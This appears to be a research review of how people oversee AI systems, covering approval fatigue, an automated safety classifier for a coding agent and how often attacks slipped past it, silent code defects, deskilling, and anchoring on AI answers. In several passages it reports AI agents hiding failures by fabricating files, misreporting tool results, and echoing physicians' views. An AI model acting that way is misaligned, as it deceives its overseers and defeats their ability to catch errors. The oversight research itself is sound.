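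Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each tester saw the command, so people who reached their fiftieth request may have differed in other ways. Fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may have already developed a habit of approving requests through other work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or not have cared much about an environment that wasn't theirs.

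Approving requests without reading them also leads people to switch the requests off. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. Without the requests, users have no chance to refuse a dangerous command, though they lose little if they were already approving everything.

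People are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. They probably reject many of them out of preference rather than because they caught an error. Still, the rejections suggest that the same people do exercise judgement when requests are rare and concern something they have a view on.

### From approving steps to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely than new users to let it run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops), and experienced users in about 9%.

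Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In the opening section's terms, they move from being in the loop to being on it. Stepping in only when needed suits actions that a person can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible, although Claude itself classified the actions.

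The interruptions are weak evidence that anyone is catching errors. When Claude sorted a sample of them by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the mix is the same for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed it. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions are also likely to be the ones it works well for, so the figures don't show how any one person changes.

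On Anthropic's interface for developers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but 67% of those in complex tasks, where one might want their involvement most. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical.

### Screening actions automatically

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by giving most approvals to another AI model. In "auto mode", which became the default for new sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, a classifier decides whether each risky action may go ahead. According to Anthropic, an early version let the agent read files and edit code inside the project without a check. Everything else, such as running shell commands or contacting outside services, went to the classifier.

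The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the human.

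Anthropic published error rates for both stages.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through, the same trade-off a human reviewer makes when she moves her threshold. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the full classifier blocks about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, while the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless ones. Most of the full classifier's blocks are therefore mistakes, but a mistaken block usually requires only a second attempt.

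The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

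In the experiment with paid testers, a later version of the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those 937, and they refused only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number blocked only to 943, or 89.6%. If the two had made their errors independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

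These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and it reports no false-alarm rate for this experiment. The experiment also compares the classifier only with people who were clicking through requests. Anthropic concedes that the early version was arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each request carefully, and says the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

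The classifier also does only part of the reviewer's job. It checks for actions that are destructive, leak information or exceed the agent's authority. It doesn't check for errors such as a function that calculates the wrong total, so the programmer still has to find those.

### Trusting the plan and the tests

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out plans with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review and used shortcuts to cope.

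One shortcut is to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Another, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise the study, is to treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Both make sense when a programmer has limited time for review, since she can read a plan in a few minutes and a test suite runs without her.

Each shortcut misses certain errors, though. A reviewer can approve a plan that includes subtracting refunds from the total, and the code can still omit that step. Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. If the agent writes the tests as well as the code, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass.

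### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find silent defects, which are errors that cause no visible failure and can be found only by active checking. In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two others, and had a silent defect but passed the tests in the remaining two.

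The participants had to get the tests to pass before they could hand in their work. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

One task was to add up gym members' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not reveal it.

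Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39% (one further task had no usable result). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have done little to identify the bad code.

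Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each failure happened. Carelessness in the ordinary sense explains few of the failures, since participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks.

| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
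| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the failures, the participant never tested a specific way the code might be wrong. Some asked the agent to check the code or write the tests, which left the agent to decide what might have gone wrong. One participant who found a defect had noticed that the supplied example didn't cover one of the requirements, and wrote a test for that requirement.

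Better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. More time probably helps, but some of the difference must be time spent repairing the defect after finding it. Participants also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, so a manager who judged reviewers by how much they typed could easily misjudge which ones were catching defects.

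After the first of two rounds of three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, though their confidence hardly changed. In the second round they targeted their checks better and read the results more accurately, but they didn't check more often. Practice could explain some of this improvement, and participants may simply have learned from the feedback that the study contained traps.

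Visible failures had a less certain effect. When a silent defect immediately followed a task with failing tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, and that a single success is enough to undo this effect.

The second group had only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. Participants caught the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but caught an error that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable in only 1 of 12. The difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty. However, participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed it 39% of the time. If extra care merely wore off, detection should have fallen back to about that level,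 not to 9.1%. The result is consistent with a visible failure briefly making people more careful, but chance or the mix of tasks probably exaggerated the effect.

As in other laboratory studies, errors were more common than in real work, and the participants had little at stake. One participant reported making less effort for that reason. But the code was probably easier to review than most, since each task involved a single function instead of the thousands of lines an agent can produce in an afternoon.

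## How relying on AI affects the skill needed to check it

In the experiment on silent defects, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. If skill explains that gap, an organisation that relies on experts to check its AI also has to make sure it continues to have them.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why overseeing an automated system is hard. Designers automate most of the work and leave a human operator to monitor the system and handle whatever it can't. The operator no longer gets practice from ordinary work, and the cases that still need a person are rare and difficult. The operator therefore needs more training than before the automation.

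Relying on AI can make people less able to check its work in three ways. A radiologist with twenty years' experience may get worse at reading scans unaided. A trainee who has always had the tool may never learn to read them properly. A highly skilled programmer may not know what her AI agent has been doing for the past hour.

### Experts with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. They averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

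In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen. As part of a trial, the tool ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 795 | 28.4% |
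| After, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

It's much less clear that the doctors had lost skill. The last row of the table doesn't fit that explanation well, because even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived (although this difference could be chance). Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

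The drop was also uneven. Detection by the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop, while detection by the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. A group that starts with an unusually high rate tends to fall back anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may have happened at the centres with the best initial results. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

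Even if the AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time for doctors to lose an ability they had built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, which sounds more like a change of habit. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. Nobody measured where the doctors' effort went. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating.

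A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
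|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unassisted detection changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a drop as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

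Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline after the tool's introduction, though improvement from practice could have hidden a loss there as well.

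### Novices who learn with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because it includes a randomised trial. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

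The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that didn't averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is probably the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to work out how to fix them.

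They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
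| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as the group without AI. This suggests that people can learn while using AI. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with.

The trial measured what people knew after about an hour with a new library. It didn't test them on reviewing an AI's code, so the conclusion that they would make worse overseers is a reasonable inference. They also had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for work.

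*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from a logic-puzzle experiment. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Making the help cheaper led people to use it more.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise for contests, for a pattern it associates with AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, those who had shifted further towards the pattern did better without AI. The paper attributes this to selection, because a contest that bans AI admits people who used it to learn and screens out people who let it do their practice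 for them. An employer that hires on the basis of AI-assisted work doesn't screen people in this way.

It is hard to tell how far these results extend to years of ordinary work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the datasets with millions of AI interactions generally contain no learning outcomes, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

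### Losing track of the work

An overseer can keep her skill and still be unable to step in, because she doesn't know the current state of the work. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. A programmer who writes a function herself knows which cases she considered and which she put off. If an agent writes it, she has to reconstruct this from the code and the agent's log.

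For AI agents, the evidence for this loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for the other two losses. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on older research on automation, developers' own accounts, and the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which describes developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review". These sources make the problem plausible, but they don't show how many errors people miss because of it.

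More programming practice wouldn't fix this loss. The programmer needs a good record of what the agent did and time to catch up before an emergency, when she may have only minutes to act.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues group these losses under the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities oversight depends on, including critical thinking, vigilance and domain knowledge.

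These studies don't fully support the claim that relying on AI erodes the skill needed to check it. The endoscopists and programmers were using AI to do a task, and none of them had the separate job of overseeing it. Reviewing, at least when done carefully, might preserve more skill than delegating, because the reviewer still has to work out the right answer. People can also check badly without having lost skill. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians' own first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, even though the physicians often replaced them with the AI's wrong answers.

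Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a feedback loop can develop. A tired or out-of-touch overseer approves an agent's plans because they read well. The developer treats her approvals as successes and trains the agent on them. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without anyone intending it, because approval is easier to measure than whether the agent did the right thing.

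The links in this loop have very different amounts of support.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Using AI weakens skill | A randomised trial with novices; conflicting studies of experts |
| Less skilled people catch fewer errors | Comparisons between people, as in the silent-defect experiment, but not of the same people as their skill changes |
| People approve things they should refuse | Anthropic's test, in which 86% of testers approved a dangerous command, though not necessarily for lack of skill |
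| Developers train models on careless approvals | Training on human feedback is common; how much of it comes from careless overseers is unknown |
| This training makes outputs easier to approve | Users prefer and trust models that flatter them; no direct test with overseers |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and they offer no case in which all of it has happened.

Part of the loop could operate even if the overseer's skill never changed. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones in every 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or half of all errors. The developer then trains the agent on her rejections, which removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. She now catches about 17% of the errors that remain. Users are slightly better off, since about 45 errors get through instead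 of 50, but her review catches only about 10 errors where it used to catch 50.

The result would be much worse if the model learned to make its obvious errors look subtle. With 100 subtle errors, 90 would get through. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. That work shows that agents can conceal errors, but not that they learned to do so from overseers' approvals.

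### Will people adapt, or stop needing the skill?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as it works, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. As evidence of harm, they cite users' reports of declining attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model.

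The reply shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but people can get better at hard tasks. In the silent-defect experiment, participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Reduced brain connectivity during a task is also weak evidence of whether someone can still do the task alone a month later. The argument about speed is more persuasive, since a reviewer who has learned one model's weaknesses may have to start again with the next.

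Another objection is that the lost skill won't be needed. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilots, and think reallocating skill is harmless if institutions preserve what people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. People can clearly do without some skills. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search.

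Even if reviewers lose the skill of checking, fewer errors may get through if the AI improves enough. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, 5% of outputs end up wrong. If a better AI is wrong 3% of the time, only 3% end up wrong even when the reviewer can no longer catch any errors. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* notes that the leading model now scores about 94% on a test of doctoral-level science questions that human experts answer about 65% correctly. Even an expert who had kept all her skill might be a poor judge of the model's answers to such questions.

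Mitchell and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Those requirements give organisations a reason to keep overseers, but they don't ensure that the overseers will catch anything. A better reason to preserve the skill is that the 3% error rate is an average. An update or an unfamiliar kind of case could push it far higher, and Bainbridge's operator would then face the cases she had stopped practising.

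### Keeping the skill alive

The obvious remedy is to have people regularly do the work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. The World Economic Forum article recommends that institutions require such practice, as airlines do with pilots. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

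These proposals are sensible, but none is backed by a trial showing that it preserves the ability to catch an AI's errors. The colonoscopy results give some reason to doubt that they would. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, which is far more unassisted work than most organisations would schedule. If their skill did decline, alternating between working with and without AI wasn't enough to prevent it. Perhaps they needed feedback on what they had missed, which ordinary colonoscopy doesn't provide.

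The Norwegian results are more encouraging, since doctors who went back to working without AI performed about as well as before. They may have recovered a lost skill or never lost it.

Working without AI may also harm patients. In the months after the AI arrived, the Polish doctors found adenomas in about 3 fewer patients per 100 with the AI off than with it on, though this difference could be due to chance. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so practising without it would apparently not harm their patients.

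Simulation avoids this drawback, and it can supply the rare cases that routine practice doesn't. If a dangerous pattern appears once in 1,000 scans and a radiologist reads 50 scans a month without AI, she'll see it about once every 20 months. In a simulator, she can work through ten examples in an afternoon and find out immediately which ones she missed. But a simulator can only include failures that someone has already thought of.

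For novices, how they use the AI may matter more than how often they work without it. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest having trainees attempt the work themselves, ask the AI about concepts, and make sure they understand any code it writes. Shen and Tamkin also mention learning modes in commercial products that are meant to encourage this. A randomised trial that assigned people to these ways of working would show whether the methods help or whether better learners just tend to choose them.

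## What to show the reviewer, and in what order

Even a radiologist who has lost none of her skill can fail to apply it to a scan if she sees the AI tool's answer first. This is due to anchoring, the influence of a first answer on later judgements. A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer is no longer an independent check on it, because whatever misled the AI now affects her judgement too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and the radiologist misses 10% of its errors when she judges alone but 50% after seeing its answers. Seeing the answers then raises the number of errors she misses from 10 to 50, even though the scans and her skill are the same.

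*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's errors resembled the model's more closely when they had AI assistance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how much an AI's estimates influenced pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's number, so a pathologist who began at 30% and saw 50% would end near 40%. They moved whether or not the AI's number was better than theirs, and they moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. But when the pathologist's first estimate was right, moving halfway adds half of the AI's error to her final one.

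Anchoring can also raise accuracy, which makes the research on it harder to interpret. Suppose our radiologist would misjudge 10% of the cases the tool gets right if she worked alone, but only 1% if she saw the tool's answers first.

| | AI errors that get through | Correct answers she overturns | Wrong results per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Sees the answer first | 50 | 9 | 59 |

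A reviewer who sees the AI's answer lets through five times as many of its errors as she would judging alone, but she still has fewer wrong results because seeing the answer prevents most of her own mistakes. Judging alone is better only if missing an AI error is more than about twice as bad as overturning a correct answer.

A randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found a favourable balance of this kind. In 5,264 AI-assisted readings, pathologists replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one 477 times and lost accuracy 32 times, including 12 times when they adopted a wrong AI answer. These counts don't show that pathologists resisted wrong answers well, because the AI may rarely have given any. To measure that, we would need to know how often the AI was wrong in cases the pathologist got right unaided.

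### Judging before seeing the answer

Judge-first review is meant to prevent anchoring. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had one of three cognitive forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they had to click to see the suggestion, or they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how accurately participants picked the ingredient to remove.

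| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the benefit isn't specific to judging first.

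Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so if forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Calculated from the averages, accuracy on the questions the AI got right was about 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. The five-point gap could be chance, but it is what one would expect if forcing made people more willing to reject any suggestion, right or wrong.

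More recent results are mixed at best. Judging first had no measurable benefit in the heart-sound experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. One group could use the AI from the start. The other wrote an assessment first, pasted it into the AI along with the case, and then kept or revised it. The AI-first group scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the assessment-first group 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

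Physicians who judged the case first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first. The 57-second gap wasn't statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), and physicians' own first answers scored 75%, so they had a lot to gain from following it. The trial is therefore better evidence on how to benefit from a strong AI than on how to catch its errors.

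The AI's answers also seem to have anchored on the physicians'. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering what the physician had written, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. An AI that does this can repeat a physician's mistake in what looks like an independent second opinion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both judgements before either can influence the other, though it presents this as an untested idea.

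Reviewers who have their own view may not use it well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and checked an AI's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could partly tell the two apart. But their doubts about the AI had little effect on when they changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

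Even when judging first doesn't improve the final decision, it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought on her own. A hospital could send scans on which she and the tool disagree to another radiologist, or treat a rise in disagreements as a sign that the tool is getting worse. That rise would be hard to see in the final answers if reviewers tended to defer to the tool. However, the reviewer has to read every scan fully without help, which uses up most of the time the tool might have saved.

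### Delayed advice and advice on request

A delay gives the reviewer time to form a view but doesn't require her to record it. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment would add 25 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 50 scans. She could also spend the wait reading email, and the hospital would have no record of a first judgement.

Advice on request takes no extra time and avoids the resistance that unsolicited advice can provoke. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it partly because it lets people keep practising unaided. But the reviewer decides when to ask, and she is unlikely to ask about a bleed she hasn't noticed. If she asks every time out of habit, the effect is the same as showing her the AI's answer first.

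Neither design transfers easily to AI agents, because a programmer can't review an agent's code without seeing it. But before she reads the code, she could list the cases it must handle. If her list includes "refunds", she knows to look for how the code handles them. This seems a promising form of judge-first review for agents, but it needs testing.

### When explanations help and when they persuade

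Developers add explanations so that a reviewer can see where an AI went wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without the AI.

A mark on a suspected bleed passes this test, but an explanation of why the tool found no bleed usually fails it, because the radiologist still has to search the whole scan. A programmer can easily check an agent's worked example in which a charge and an equal refund add up to zero, but the agent's written assurance that the code handles refunds gives her much less to check.

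When checking is hard, people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI recognised, so a careful participant could have noticed a missing ingredient, such as rice. Few did when the suggestion appeared immediately. But every version with AI included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation made people more trusting.

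Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users, but often don't improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Getting people to verify answers actively looked more promising. Romeo and Conti treat automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, so the review doesn't show whether explanations reduce one more than the other.

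Medical studies fit this pattern only partly. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which a biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and explanations didn't fully restore it. But AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that explanations in breast imaging helped less experienced readers more. Novices may have more to learn from a good explanation, but they may also be less able to recognise a bad one.

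### Showing how sure the AI is

A reviewer can read a display of the AI's confidence in a second or two and use it to focus on the cases that need checking. Whether the reviewer catches more errors as a result depends on how many of the errors are in low-confidence cases.

Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer catches half of them without a confidence display. With the display, she carefully checks the outputs marked uncertain and catches 80% of their errors, but she skims the ones marked confident and catches only 20%.

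| Errors among the uncertain outputs | Errors among the confident outputs | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 62 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 38 |

With these invented numbers, the display helps only if more than half of the errors are among the uncertain outputs. It makes confident errors harder to catch in every case.

In the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. General warnings about AI error don't identify which answers to doubt, and they have a mixed record. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that, in three experiments in a medical setting, people took on an AI's biases less when they were warned. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even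 when told the system was unreliable.

A developer can go further and hide the answers that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians. Each treated nine simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI scored pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately. When the AI was likely to be wrong about a condition, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without the AI and 50% when they saw its prediction.

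Hiding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. Clinicians instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. They had already ticked a box confirming that this message didn't reveal whether the AI had predicted that the patient had the condition, but they still left more conditions untreated than they did without the AI. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong.

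The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and hid every wrong one along with a few right ones. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would presumably do worse. Undertreatment may also be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients, so hiding predictions could do harm even where it improves accuracy.

### Evidence before the summary

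A reviewer can also look at the evidence before she sees the AI's answer. She doesn't have to write down a judgement, but she will have something to compare the answer with.

In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and a set of user reviews of a product, in one order or the other, and then rated the product. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came first, while the user reviews had the same influence in either position. Putting the summary second takes no extra time if the reader is going to read both. The experiment did not measure whether people noticed mistakes in the summary.

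Forensic scientists use a similar idea called sequential unmasking, in which an expert sees the evidence in a planned order that holds back potentially biasing information. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends a version of it for mental health assessments and argues that experts can't remove their biases through self-awareness alone. But *Bias is persistent*, a preregistered experiment on forensic assessment, notes a lack of empirical studies supporting the advice to begin with the most relevant information. Its title suggests that bias remains even when experts follow that advice.

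For agents, the raw evidence is the log of commands, tool outputs and changed files. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent can misreport what its tools returned, and that its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. They suggest that auditors compare the agent's summaries with the log. If a summary says that all tests passed, a reviewer may not be able to tell from it whether the agent ran them, but the log shows which tests ran.

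Raw evidence probably takes a reviewer the most time to read. If an agent's summary takes one minute to read and its log takes 20, she can't read every log. A good interface would link each claim in the summary to the part of the log that supports it. That makes false claims quick to spot, but it doesn't reveal actions the summary leaves out.

### Asking for a reason

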